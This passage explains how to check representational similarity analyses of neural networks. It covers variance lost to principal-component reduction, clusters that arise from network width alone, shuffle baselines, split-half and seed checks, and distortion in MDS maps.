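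Reducing the number of neurons also saves time. He and colleagues kept at most 1,000 principal components per layer, which preserved at least 75% of the variance. Even so, keeping 75% can leave a representation 30 degrees from its reduced version, because the cosine of the angle between them is the square root of the share of variance kept.

### Checking that clusters are real

Hierarchical clustering produces a tree from any table of distances, even when the networks are unrelated. Differences in width alone can create a convincing cluster. For example, suppose 10 unrelated networks have 1,000 neurons each, 10 more have 10 neurons each, and all the neurons respond independently to 1,000 inputs. Two wide networks will appear about 41 degrees apart, while any pair that includes a narrow network will appear about 84 or 85 degrees apart, so the wide networks will form a tight group.

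Shuffling each network's inputs separately, as is done to correct for chance, also reveals this kind of artefact. Any clusters that remain after the shuffle do not reflect shared responses. Gröger and colleagues also recommend reporting how often a shuffled score is as high as the real one. Their calibrated scores are best used only as a check, since subtracting a different chance level from each pair's score can break the triangle inequality.

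A researcher can check for sampling error by dividing the inputs into two random halves and clustering the networks on each half. Clusters that appear in only one half probably depend on the particular inputs. Training each design with several seeds gives a baseline for judging the distances between designs. If networks of the same design are as far apart as networks of different designs, a cluster of designs has little meaning.

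Clusters seen on a map should also appear in the original table of distances, which contains no embedding error. An analysis that requires vectors should be repeated with different MDS starting points and more dimensions. Distortion in the pairs that define a cluster matters more than the average distortion, because a map can preserve most distances and still misplace the few networks that seem to form a group.
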